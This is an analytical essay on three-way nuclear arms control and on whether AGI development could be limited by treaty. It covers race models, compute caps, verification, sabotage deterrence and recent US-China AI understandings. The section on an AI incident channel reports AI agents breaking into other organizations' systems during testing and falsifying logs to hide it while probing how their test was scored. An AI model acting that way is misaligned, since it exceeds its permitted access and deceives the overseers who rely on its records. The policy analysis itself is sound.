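Leaders can stop tying an agreement to other disputes if they want it enough. Gorbachev did so with missile defense in 1987, and Putin's offer of a year's restraint in September 2025 did not depend on Ukraine, Britain or France. The hardest obstacle now is that the three governments' conditions are circular. Washington won't limit its forces with Moscow alone, Beijing won't join until Washington and Moscow have cut theirs, and Moscow says it respects Beijing's refusal.

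### Allies and smaller states

American allies such as Japan and Germany have no nuclear weapons and rely on extended deterrence, the American promise to use nuclear weapons in their defense. In its working paper, China asks the nuclear powers to abolish such promises and proposes a treaty in which they pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. That pledge would rule out a nuclear response to a conventional invasion of an ally. An American president could therefore offer Beijing something it wants at the allies' expense.

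Ukraine's fear of being left out is the most immediate. Before the Shenzhen summit, Ukraine and its supporters worried that Trump and Putin would agree on concessions without it, though Trump promised to consult Volodymyr Zelensky, Ukraine's president, according to Hindustan Times' *Xi says China-US ties 'stable and improved' ahead of trilateral meeting*. Shortly before the summit, a Ukrainian strike brought down part of the bridge linking Russia to Crimea. Elizabeth Wishnick, an American specialist on China and Russia, took this as a message that the war could not end without Ukraine and Europe. The days when leaders could decide the world's fate around a table "are over", she says in Fulco's *Trump, Xi, And Putin Make History, But No Breakthroughs*.

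Countries that feel left out can also build weapons. China denounced the 1963 test ban, which Washington, Moscow and London had negotiated, as an attempt to protect their monopoly, and exploded its first bomb the next year. It would almost certainly have done so anyway, but its test shows how little a great-power treaty binds a country that rejects it.

Germany and several other European allies of the United States already want French or British nuclear protection in addition to America's, SIPRI reports. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron ordered an increase in France's warheads and said France would stop publishing their number. These moves began without any three-way deal, and Russia's war is a large part of the reason, but an agreement that looked like a bargain over Europe would strengthen the case for them.

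Most of the world's countries have a different grievance. They agreed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to acquire nuclear weapons, partly because the five recognized nuclear powers promised to pursue disarmament. In May 2026 the treaty's review conference ended without an agreed document for the third time in a row. That failure is weak evidence of anger at great-power bargaining, since Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, blame disputes among a handful of states, including Iran and the United States.

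The reply to these complaints is that only the largest powers can make large cuts. DiNanno told the Geneva conference that limits on nuclear weapons can come only from the states that have them. The six nuclear-armed states other than the United States, Russia and China own about 9% of the world's warheads, so more than 11,000 would remain if all six disarmed.

This is a good argument for letting the three go first, but it gets weaker the more they cut. Britain and France together have about a ninth as many usable warheads as Russia. If Russia cut to 1,000, the two would have half as many as Russia, and Moscow could hardly ignore them. China has a similar problem with India, which is developing missiles that can reach all of China. A cap of 1,000 would probably have to include these countries, though a cap near today's levels could leave them out.

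### Other ways to begin

The simplest alternative to three-way talks is for the United States and Russia to limit themselves first. China has asked for this, and in a working paper it urged Washington to take up Putin's offer. Rubio said in February that real arms control without China was "impossible". Kimball (2026) criticizes that position in *The End of New START Requires A More Coherent Approach*. DiNanno argues that China used the years of American and Russian restraint to expand its arsenal.

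That objection is reasonable against a long treaty but weak against a one-year deal. Even at its fastest recent pace, China would have added about 100 warheads in that year, compared with a usable American stockpile of 3,700. A better objection is that Putin's offer didn't include inspections, as CSIS's *Three Truths About the End of New START* points out.

A longer two-way treaty could allow both sides to build more if China passed a stated number. A similar clause in the London Naval Treaty of 1936 protected the members but did not restrain Japan, which stayed out of the treaty. In 1938 Japan refused to say what battleships it was building, so Britain, France and the United States raised their own limit from 35,000 tons to 45,000.

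A freeze by all five recognized nuclear powers would include Britain and France, as Russia wants, and the five already have a forum for talks. But it would still freeze China at its present disadvantage. France would have to reverse Macron's order to enlarge its arsenal, and Britain, which raised its ceiling from 225 warheads to 260 in 2021, would have to give up the increase. Both have stopped publishing their warhead numbers, so the other three would have trouble checking whether they were complying.

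Reducing risks before discussing numbers avoids the argument over ratios. But Russia's linkage remains an obstacle, and China has been reluctant to commit even to launch notifications.

Nuclear testing may be a better place to start, because a ban sets the same limit of zero for every party, as the 1987 treaty did for intermediate-range missiles. Countries are also arguing about testing now. In February DiNanno accused China of secretly conducting a nuclear test on June 22, 2020, and muffling it to hide it from seismic monitors. China called the charge groundless. Trump has threatened to resume American testing "on an equal basis". Kimball, writing for the Arms Control Association, suggests that the five powers reaffirm the test ban treaty and agree on voluntary technical measures to detect very small explosions. These could include visits to the test sites in Nevada, at Novaya Zemlya in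 the Russian Arctic and at Lop Nur in western China. The powers could do all this without first deciding how many warheads China may own.

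## How artificial general intelligence differs from nuclear weapons as a subject for a deal

Leaders who want to limit AGI can borrow from arms control only to the extent that AGI resembles a nuclear weapon. Unlike a warhead, AI software has civilian uses and can change between inspections.

### Telling a weapon from a product

*Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) sorts 24 military technologies by how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses and by how widely armies and businesses use them. The second quality matters because inspectors checking a widely used technology will see a lot that has nothing to do with the deal.

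| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles since about 1970: treaties with few obstacles | Warships, combat aircraft: treaties with no inspectors or restricted ones |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Making nuclear bomb material: treaties with intrusive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons, satellites since about 1970: almost no treaties |

A technology can move into or out of the bottom right cell, the "dead zone". In the early 1960s, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles shared boosters and launch sites, so the United States wanted inspectors at both, and the Soviet Union refused. A decade later, the missiles were in silos and looked nothing like space launchers, and the United States dropped the demand.

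When the United States and the Soviet Union discussed banning anti-satellite weapons in 1978, the Soviets wanted to include the American Space Shuttle, because a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Those talks failed, as did two more rounds in the 1980s.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are also hard to tell apart, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can enrich it for bombs. Governments still let inspectors in, because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967, West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow they were not building a bomb.

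Vaynman and Volpe expect AI to stay in the "dead zone" of technologies that are hard to bring under arms control. The same model can write software for a bank or a missile, and an inspector who looked closely enough to tell which would also learn about many other military and commercial systems. Only five technologies in their data fall in the dead zone, and they graded these themselves, so the pattern is suggestive at best. One of the five, biotechnology, has a treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, though nobody can properly check compliance with it.

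The prediction also depends on what a deal tries to limit. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept that governments cannot control AI in general. But they think a project to build superintelligence would be noticeable because it would need the largest data centers in the world. They also think the economy could not yet depend on superintelligence, since nobody would have built it. They concede in a footnote that better algorithms could shrink such a project and make it harder to police.

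### Companies build it

Trump, Putin and Xi can order their armed forces to dismantle warheads, but private companies are building the most advanced AI and racing one another to do it. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who was asked in January whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too and replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but added that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to get. If they meant it, they were describing a stag hunt, a game in which each player prefers to cooperate as long as the others do.

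Amodei called in September for companies to slow down, and Hassabis, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced support. Critics replied that government intervention could mainly protect the profits of the leading firms. An agreement between presidents would have to bind these companies, and both governments would depend on them to learn what they had built.

More organizations can attempt AGI than can build a nuclear bomb. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, while only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Leaders of several of the programs dismissed safety concerns. Most of the 72 had no chance of leading the field, but if many groups could build a dangerous system, whether one got built would depend on the least cautious group.

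Private development of AI has one advantage for a deal. When a company sells access to a model, outsiders can test what the model can do, whereas governments do not let rivals test their nuclear warheads. This advantage disappears when companies keep their strongest models to themselves.

### Whether coming second is worth anything

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States and still built an arsenal that deterred attack. Some people expect that a country that develops AGI second won't be able to catch up in this way. According to Katzke and Futerman, superintelligence, a stronger technology than AGI, would give its first owner a decisive military advantage only if its abilities increased very quickly, since rivals could keep up with gradual gains. It would also have to stop a nuclear power from retaliating, for instance by finding that country's submarines.

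Nobody knows whether either condition will hold. Katzke and Futerman grant both for the sake of argument, and argue that anyone who believes them should want restraint. If superintelligence would leave China or Russia helpless, those countries would have good reason to attack an American project before it was finished. They might hold off if they thought they could win the race, but then the race would be close and the United States would have no lead to give it time for safety work. A machine able to defeat any army would also be the most dangerous one to lose control of, and whoever controlled it could overpower the American government as easily as a foreign one.

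Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with numbers. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Holding back is then the better choice if the chance that the rival also holds back is above one in nine, compared with one in two in the earlier stag hunt.

The result depends heavily on the payoff of 2 for sole possession. A leader who was confident of controlling the machine might value sole possession at more than 10, which would turn the game back into a prisoner's dilemma. According to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins with AI wins". The argument persuades people who believe both that the lead would be decisive and that the race would be very dangerous, and many people believe only one of these.

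Even a government that fears disaster might race. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, Washington thinks its own project has a 10% chance of ending in disaster. It carries on because it thinks stopping would leave a 20% chance of China building superintelligence, which it considers just as bad. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful, arguing in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium.

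Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, makes the most serious objection, which is that a shared catastrophe may not deter anyone. Here is the logic with invented numbers. Winning the race is worth 10 and losing it 0, and there is a 20% chance that the first AGI ruins everyone, whoever builds it:

| Cost of ruin to each side | Going first | Going second | Nobody builds it |
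|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −12 | −20 | 0 |
| 1,000 | −192 | −200 | 0 |

Going first is better than going second by 8 in both rows. The loss from ruin falls on both sides, so it cancels out of the comparison, and each side hurries towards an outcome that leaves both worse off than if neither had started.

The cancellation works only if somebody is certain to build AGI. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, mutual restraint is stable when the danger outweighs the advantage of being first. Tan replies that the model describes the choice before a race has begun, and thinks this race is already under way. Leaders would be using a deal to try to make mutual restraint possible again, which can work only if each side believes the other has stopped.

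Tan also suggests sharing the prize. If the winner gave the loser half, neither would gain by going first. But a country with a decisive lead could refuse to share, which is a clear example of the commitment problem.

### How rivalry and information change the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents the best-known model of an AI race, in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's skill is drawn at random between 0 and µ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own working AI at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's working AI at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

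If teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), where n is the number of teams, as long as µ is below en. Their formulas give these chances when µ is 1:

| | Nobody knows any team's skill | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, full enmity | 80% | 83% | 83% |
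| Two teams, half enmity | 0% | 56% | 42% |

More teams make the race more dangerous, which is one reason to prefer a few large projects to many small ones, although extra teams can reduce the danger when information is private and differences in skill are larger. Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and leaders might reduce enmity by meeting. Surprisingly, the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to catch up, and a team that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead.

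That would be an argument against inspections, but the teams in this model choose their safety level once and never react to each other. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that can watch each other and respond. Each firm's profits grow as its technology improves and shrink as its rival's improves, and the risk of disaster rises as the leading technology advances. A firm that stops cannot restart.

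Even firms that can observe each other perfectly continue for too long. In one illustrative example from Fudenberg and Koh, two firms that could agree to stop together would do best to stop when the cumulative chance of disaster reached about 22%, but competing firms stop somewhere between 44% and 78%. They do stop, because each knows that its rival will see it stop and will then want to stop too. If each learns too slowly that the other has stopped, both may carry on until disaster is certain.

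Trust also matters in this model if each firm thinks its rival may be the kind that never stops. If trust is low, both race to disaster. At middling levels of trust, faster detection can worsen the outcome before improving it, because each firm prefers to wait for the other to stop first.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) presents a second model, in which firms can pause and resume development. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and there is danger only while the most advanced AI is ahead of it. If the danger is small compared with the profits, both firms race. If it is large, racing is no longer stable, and the firms develop AI only as fast as safety research allows. In between, racing and restraint are both stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Leaders could do the most good in that middle range. Restraint is harder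 when firms can hide their AI models, because a firm can build up a longer lead before its rival notices.

Fudenberg and Koh think their results may apply to the United States and China, though governments want more than profit. In the two models and the older one, rivalry raises the risk. Their conclusions about information differ because they treat it differently. Knowing a rival's strength can tempt a government to cut corners, while learning quickly that the rival has stopped gives it a reason to stop too. A good inspection system would report compliance and reveal as little as possible about strength.

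People in an experiment behaved roughly as the models suggest. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) paired participants who repeatedly chose between safe development and a faster, riskier kind that also earned more immediately. Early habits, the opponent's choices and fear of falling behind all contributed to unsafe choices, so attitudes to risk alone did not explain them. But the risk fell only on the player who took it, unlike in a shared catastrophe, and the choices of ordinary participants are weak evidence of how presidents with advisers would act.

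### Deterrence by sabotage

If AGI offers no second-strike force, governments might instead deter each other from an aggressive bid for sole control of superintelligence by threatening to sabotage it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes this and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with mutual assured destruction. Rivals would start with espionage and covert cyberattacks that spoil training runs and, if necessary, go on to strike data centers. Hendrycks and his colleagues think the leading AI powers are already in this position.

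Deterring a rival's AI project by sabotage requires acting earlier than nuclear deterrence does. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, and a government with missile submarines can wait for proof before it responds. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a government must notice the project, judge that it has come too close and still be able to stop it. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, from a research institute that wants to halt the development of superintelligence, argues that this works only if there is a level of AI progress that outsiders can monitor and interrupt in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* questions whether outsiders could see enough, and Wildeford is also skeptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

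In reply, AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that states will still have a strong incentive to threaten sabotage, because a rival with sole access to superhuman scientists might quickly invent weapons that made it unbeatable. That is a fair point about motives, but if a government can't reliably carry out the sabotage, its threat creates a danger of war without restraining the rival much.

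*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees some use in deterrence but expects it to slow AI development, not halt it. The paper also expects deterrence to become unstable if it rests on threats of missile attack. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* warns that a race might also raise the danger of war over Taiwan, because the island makes most of the world's advanced chips.

Sabotage also conflicts with inspection. Under New START, knowing where the other side's missiles were helped keep the peace. If both governments planned to wreck each other's data centers, a list of sites and their weak points would help the saboteurs, so each side would have more reason to refuse visits. A threat of sabotage could help enforce a deal once both sides had agreed what would count as a breach, but it would make compliance harder to check.

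### Ways to check a limit

Most proposals check the computers used to build AI, because chips and buildings are easier to find than software. Hendrycks and his colleagues want governments to track advanced chips, have the chips report their location and allow inspections. Katzke and Futerman would add whistleblowers and outside auditors. The methods are at very different stages:

| Method | What it can show | What it misses | How ready it is |
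|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | Where large data centers are | What the computers are doing; small sites | Works now for large sites |
| Chip tracking | Who owns advanced chips and roughly where they are | Smuggled chips, chips a rival makes itself, remote rental | Parts of it are simple; no treaty between rivals uses it |
| Data-center inspection | How many chips a site has and how they are connected | Hidden sites; work that stops before the visit | Familiar from arms control, untried between rivals for AI |
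| Training records | How much computation went into a particular model | Any training that the company left out | Research stage for rivals who distrust each other |
| Tests of finished models | What a model can do | Models that a company keeps hidden | Routine for released models, but not as a way to enforce a treaty |

Training records are the most ambitious option. A company would log its data and settings and save copies of the model during training. An inspector could then rerun a short stretch of training and see whether it produced the next saved copy. This would check only the logged runs. To rule out unlogged runs, the inspector would also have to know about all the company's chips, so training records depend on chip tracking. The log would also contain the secrets the company most wants to keep.

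AI researchers disagree about whether limits like these could work. Those interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One, at a leading lab, said verifying that people were obeying the rules would be "a nightmare". Another pointed out that the more concrete a red line is, the less it relates to the danger people worry about. A limit on the number of operations is concrete, for example, but the danger lies in what the finished system can do.

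AI might also help states make credible commitments. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers speculative ways for a leading state to bind itself, such as systems that stop working outside a set area. This limit is simpler than a rule against striking first because the system only has to detect its location, not determine who started a fight. Valuable assets could also degrade automatically if credible evidence shows that their owner broke a promise. A state could evade such a mechanism by training a new AI without it, so it would need some way to show that it had not done so.

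Vaynman and Volpe suggest limiting behavior instead of the technology. Two governments could agree, for instance, not to use AI for certain kinds of attack. Nobody would have to inspect a data center, but a violation would be discovered only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable for a cyberattack on a bank, but discovering a violation after the loss of control of a superintelligent system would be too late.

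### Why a fixed cap on computation erodes

A cap on training computation is the closest AI equivalent to a cap on warheads. It would limit the number of arithmetic operations a developer could use to train a model. The Biden administration's 2023 order on AI required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, until Trump revoked it.

A warhead limit from 2010 meant much the same in 2026, but researchers keep finding ways to do more with each operation. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain in algorithmic efficiency at about sixfold a year. If that rate continued, a cap of 10^26 would loosen like this:

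| Years after the deal | What 10^26 operations can do, in operations at the start | Cap needed to hold ability steady |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 6 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 3.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 2.2 × 10^28 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

After two years, a developer who obeyed the cap could train a model that would have needed 36 times the limit when the leaders signed. The cap would have to fall by the same factor to keep ruling out the same models, and cheating would get easier as it fell. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly the rate of a good 2023 chip, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 29,000 chips for 100 days. They would draw something like 40 megawatts, which is hard to hide. A run one thirty-sixth that size, or 2.8 × 10^24 operations, takes about 800 chips over the same period. They would draw a little over one megawatt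 and fit in an ordinary commercial building.

Some leading models already fall below the 10^26 threshold. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. He added that public estimates of their training computation had typically been too high. His account weakens Katzke and Futerman's claim that a dangerous project would stand out by its size, and it suggests that outsiders cannot tell how much computation went into training a model even when they can use it.

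Limits on computation could still help. Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, because researchers need it to run the experiments that make training more efficient. Limiting the total number of chips a country or company uses for AI might therefore slow those efficiency gains, while limiting single training runs would barely affect them. But a limit on total chips would also restrict hospitals, banks and everyone else who uses the same chips, which would put the deal back in the dead zone.

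### Treaties and the pace of AI

New START took 22 months to negotiate and bring into force. If a cap on computation took as long, and efficiency kept improving sixfold a year, the cap would allow about 27 times as much effective computation when it took effect as it would have when talks began.

The abilities of AI systems are changing quickly too. The evaluation group METR measures "time horizons", the length of tasks, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. METR reported in November 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, METR's highest current figure of 27 hours would double about six times in 22 months, reaching roughly 1,700 hours, or about ten months of full-time work.

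That figure is an extrapolation, and the trend could slow. METR also finds the most capable models increasingly hard to measure. Its tasks are mostly about software and have answers that testers can check. The horizon is the task length at which a model still fails half the time. A long horizon on such tasks does not show that a system can run a laboratory, win a war or escape its owners' control, and a doubling of the horizon does not mean the danger has doubled.

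Negotiators could not settle the details of an AI limit as they did for New START, because AI would change much more during the talks than the weapons covered by that treaty did. They could instead agree on a procedure for revising the limit every few months. New START's joint commission for settling disputes is a modest precedent, but it dealt with a stable list of missiles and launchers, while an AI commission would have to renegotiate the central terms of the deal at almost every meeting.

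Faster forms of agreement suit artificial general intelligence better. Two governments could pause particular kinds of AI development as quickly as Bush and Gorbachev made their parallel nuclear cuts in 1991, but they could resume just as quickly. They would also be relying on each other's word about a technology that both still want, in the field where promises are hardest to check.

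## What leaders have agreed on artificial intelligence so far

American and Chinese leaders have reached at least five understandings about AI since 2023. None of the five requires inspections or slower development, and nobody has worked out how to verify compliance with a limit on AI.

| Meeting | What the leaders agreed | Form | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woodside, California, November 2023 (Biden and Xi) | Talks between the governments on AI | Declared by both sides | One round, in Geneva in May 2024 |
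| Lima, November 2024 (Biden and Xi) | Humans keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in each side's own account | No joint text |
| Beijing, May 2026 (Trump and Xi) | A new AI dialogue | Spoken, then confirmed by officials | First session four months later |
| Washington, September 2026 (Trump and Xi) | The dialogue, plus a channel for AI incidents | Written, in two separate lists | Second session planned for November 27 |
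| Shenzhen, November 2026 (Trump and Xi) | Humans take part in major military decisions | Spoken, reported by one side | No written text |

Neither government has any agreed way to verify the other's compliance with any of them.

### From Lima to Beijing

The Lima promise is the most precise of the five because it concerns one decision about one kind of weapon. It also required little of either government, since neither was planning to let a machine launch its missiles. It doesn't cover the software that informs the decision, so a president who ordered a launch because of an AI system's false warning of incoming missiles would not have broken the promise.

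Biden and Xi's earlier plan for regular talks led to only one round, in Geneva. The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the American side and treated the talks as a matter of national security, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Beijing treated them more like its past climate talks with Washington, as one way to steady the whole relationship.

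Trump and Xi took up AI again in Beijing in May 2026. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said afterwards that the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). Four days after Trump left, a Chinese spokesman confirmed only that the governments would hold a dialogue on AI, and spoke of promoting the technology's development as well as governing it (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

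Bessent had expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, but they began after about eighteen. Quartz (2026) reported that in July the two sides had still not settled who would attend, where they would meet or what they would discuss, and that China wanted technical rather than political talks.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

The first session took place in New York on September 20, during trade talks between Bessent, the US trade representative Jamieson Greer and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier. The official Chinese report, in China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), had one sentence on AI, at the end. China's commerce ministry called the session the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultation mechanism (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)).

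Xi arrived in Washington three days later. When the visit ended, each government published its own list of results:

| | White House | China |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next session | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed, for SI incidents | Agreed, for AI incidents |

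The American wording comes from the fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), and the Chinese wording comes from Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The White House also said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". Beijing replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and continued to use the term "artificial intelligence".

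A difference in substance appeared on November 10, when Bessent said in a speech that he expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). China's summary of the September agreement had not mentioned testing.

The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported around the time of the Shenzhen summit that both sides had confirmed a second session for November 27. It isn't clear whether the session took place as planned. Bessent and He, both trade officials, lead the talks for their respective sides. This gives the dialogue powerful sponsors but also exposes it to trade disputes. The trade truce runs out in January, and Beijing has already broken off nuclear talks because of Taiwan.

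Nobody has said publicly who will staff the incident channel, what counts as an incident or what a government should do after receiving an alert, as EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) pointed out in mid-November.

### Why a channel looked useful

In 2026, AI agents broke into other organizations' computers while their makers were testing them. In June, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patients' records. In July, nearly 700 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. METR, which investigated, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how their test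 was scored. Anthropic, Meta and Google then disclosed break-ins by their own models.

None of these cases set off an international crisis. But if an American AI agent turned up inside a Chinese hospital's network, Beijing could not quickly tell whether it was a test gone wrong or an attack by the US government.

A worked example with invented numbers shows what an alert could add. Suppose Beijing finds such an agent and thinks an attack and an accident equally likely. What it should believe next depends on how reliably Washington reports real accidents, and on how often it would pass off an attack as one:

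| Accidents reported in time | Attacks passed off as accidents | Chance of an attack after an alert | Chance of an attack if no alert comes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 90% |
| 30% | 10% | 25% | 56% |
| 90% | 90% | 50% | 50% |

An alert about an accident is worthless if Beijing expects Washington to disguise attacks as accidents. An alert is more believable if it includes something an attacker would want to keep secret, such as a list of every system the agent entered. But once Beijing expects prompt warnings, it will take silence as a sign of guilt, so an unreported accident becomes more dangerous than it would be with no channel.

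Private companies are usually the first to know about an AI incident, and Washington can't report one it doesn't know about. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to require their big AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for telling each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the threshold to be serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson distinguishes research accidents from deliberate attacks using AI, and would send any incident involving nuclear command systems straight to the leaders.

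### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

The day after the Shenzhen summit, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then described a narrower rule, under which no major operation should start without a human (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The difference matters because most decisions in a war are small and fast. He did not define "major" or "involved", and an officer who approves whatever target the machine proposes could count as involved.

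VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, noted that the agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is close to what Bessent described but doesn't mention armed forces. Xi had said much the same in Washington two months earlier.

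The promise addresses a real danger. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese army wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its enemies, and that commanders under pressure may come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless someone specifies which decisions people must make. But so far the Shenzhen understanding is weaker than the Lima one. It covers far more decisions, nobody has written it down, and only one side has described it.

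Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted regulations on AI. That same day he told the Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI and would not allow it (Hürriyet Daily News' *US opposes globalist regulation of AI* (2026)). The two statements are consistent if he wants each country to regulate its own AI, but a deal would then have little to cover.

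### Chips and the wish to stay ahead

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. Chinese companies had been getting around earlier limits by renting computing power in data centers abroad. The new rule requires licenses for chips in data centers that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. It took effect on November 19, the day of the summit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026).

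Mint reported that Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was writing curbs on Chinese AI while he ran the dialogue on AI safety. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026), and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

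The chip rule may affect the pace of AI more than anything the two leaders have agreed. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, 2026) cites unnamed sources who said the Chinese company Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all its rented computing power. But the rule slows only one side. It also gives Beijing a reason to distrust any American proposal for restraint, because an agreed limit on computing power would add to a shortage that Washington had imposed. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese commentators argue the curbs will only make Chinese firms more self-sufficient.

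Neither Trump nor Xi has offered to slow AI development. When they agreed on the incident channel in September, Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, The Straits Times reported. Xi asks for human control but has not asked for a slower pace. Bessent told CNBC that the competition would not affect the military understanding, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defense against dangerous Chinese models.

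Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the National Security Council, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Sarah Kreps, who helped model the Senate's votes on arms treaties, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but have also said AI is valuable for global competition, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

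### Where Russia stands

Russia is not party to any of the five understandings. Putin joined the three-way declaration at Shenzhen, but none of its four points covers AI. None of the leading AI developers is Russian, so the United States and China can discuss runaway agents without Russia.

Leaving Russia out of the military promises is harder to justify. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders if a first strike killed the leadership. A few officers in a bunker would reportedly make the final decision, and a Russian commander said in 2011 that the system still existed. In December 2024, only Russia and North Korea voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI. Russia wants to discuss new military technologies, but only as part of talks on a long list of linked issues.

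### What leaders have been asked to do

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September, after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI called on governments to set up secure channels for warning each other about threats. Trump and Xi agreed to a channel within days, but they have not taken up the letter's request.

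In November, Anthropic's Dario Amodei made a more detailed proposal in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wants American law to require risk assessments, outside testing and independent evaluators inside the leading companies, and to let the government block risky training. He opposes a general pause but suggests waiting perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build its successor.

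Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that an industry shapes to protect itself from competitors. His suspicion is reasonable because Anthropic can afford evaluators more easily than a start-up can. But the waiting period would apply to whoever had the strongest model, so it would burden the leading firms more than those behind them.

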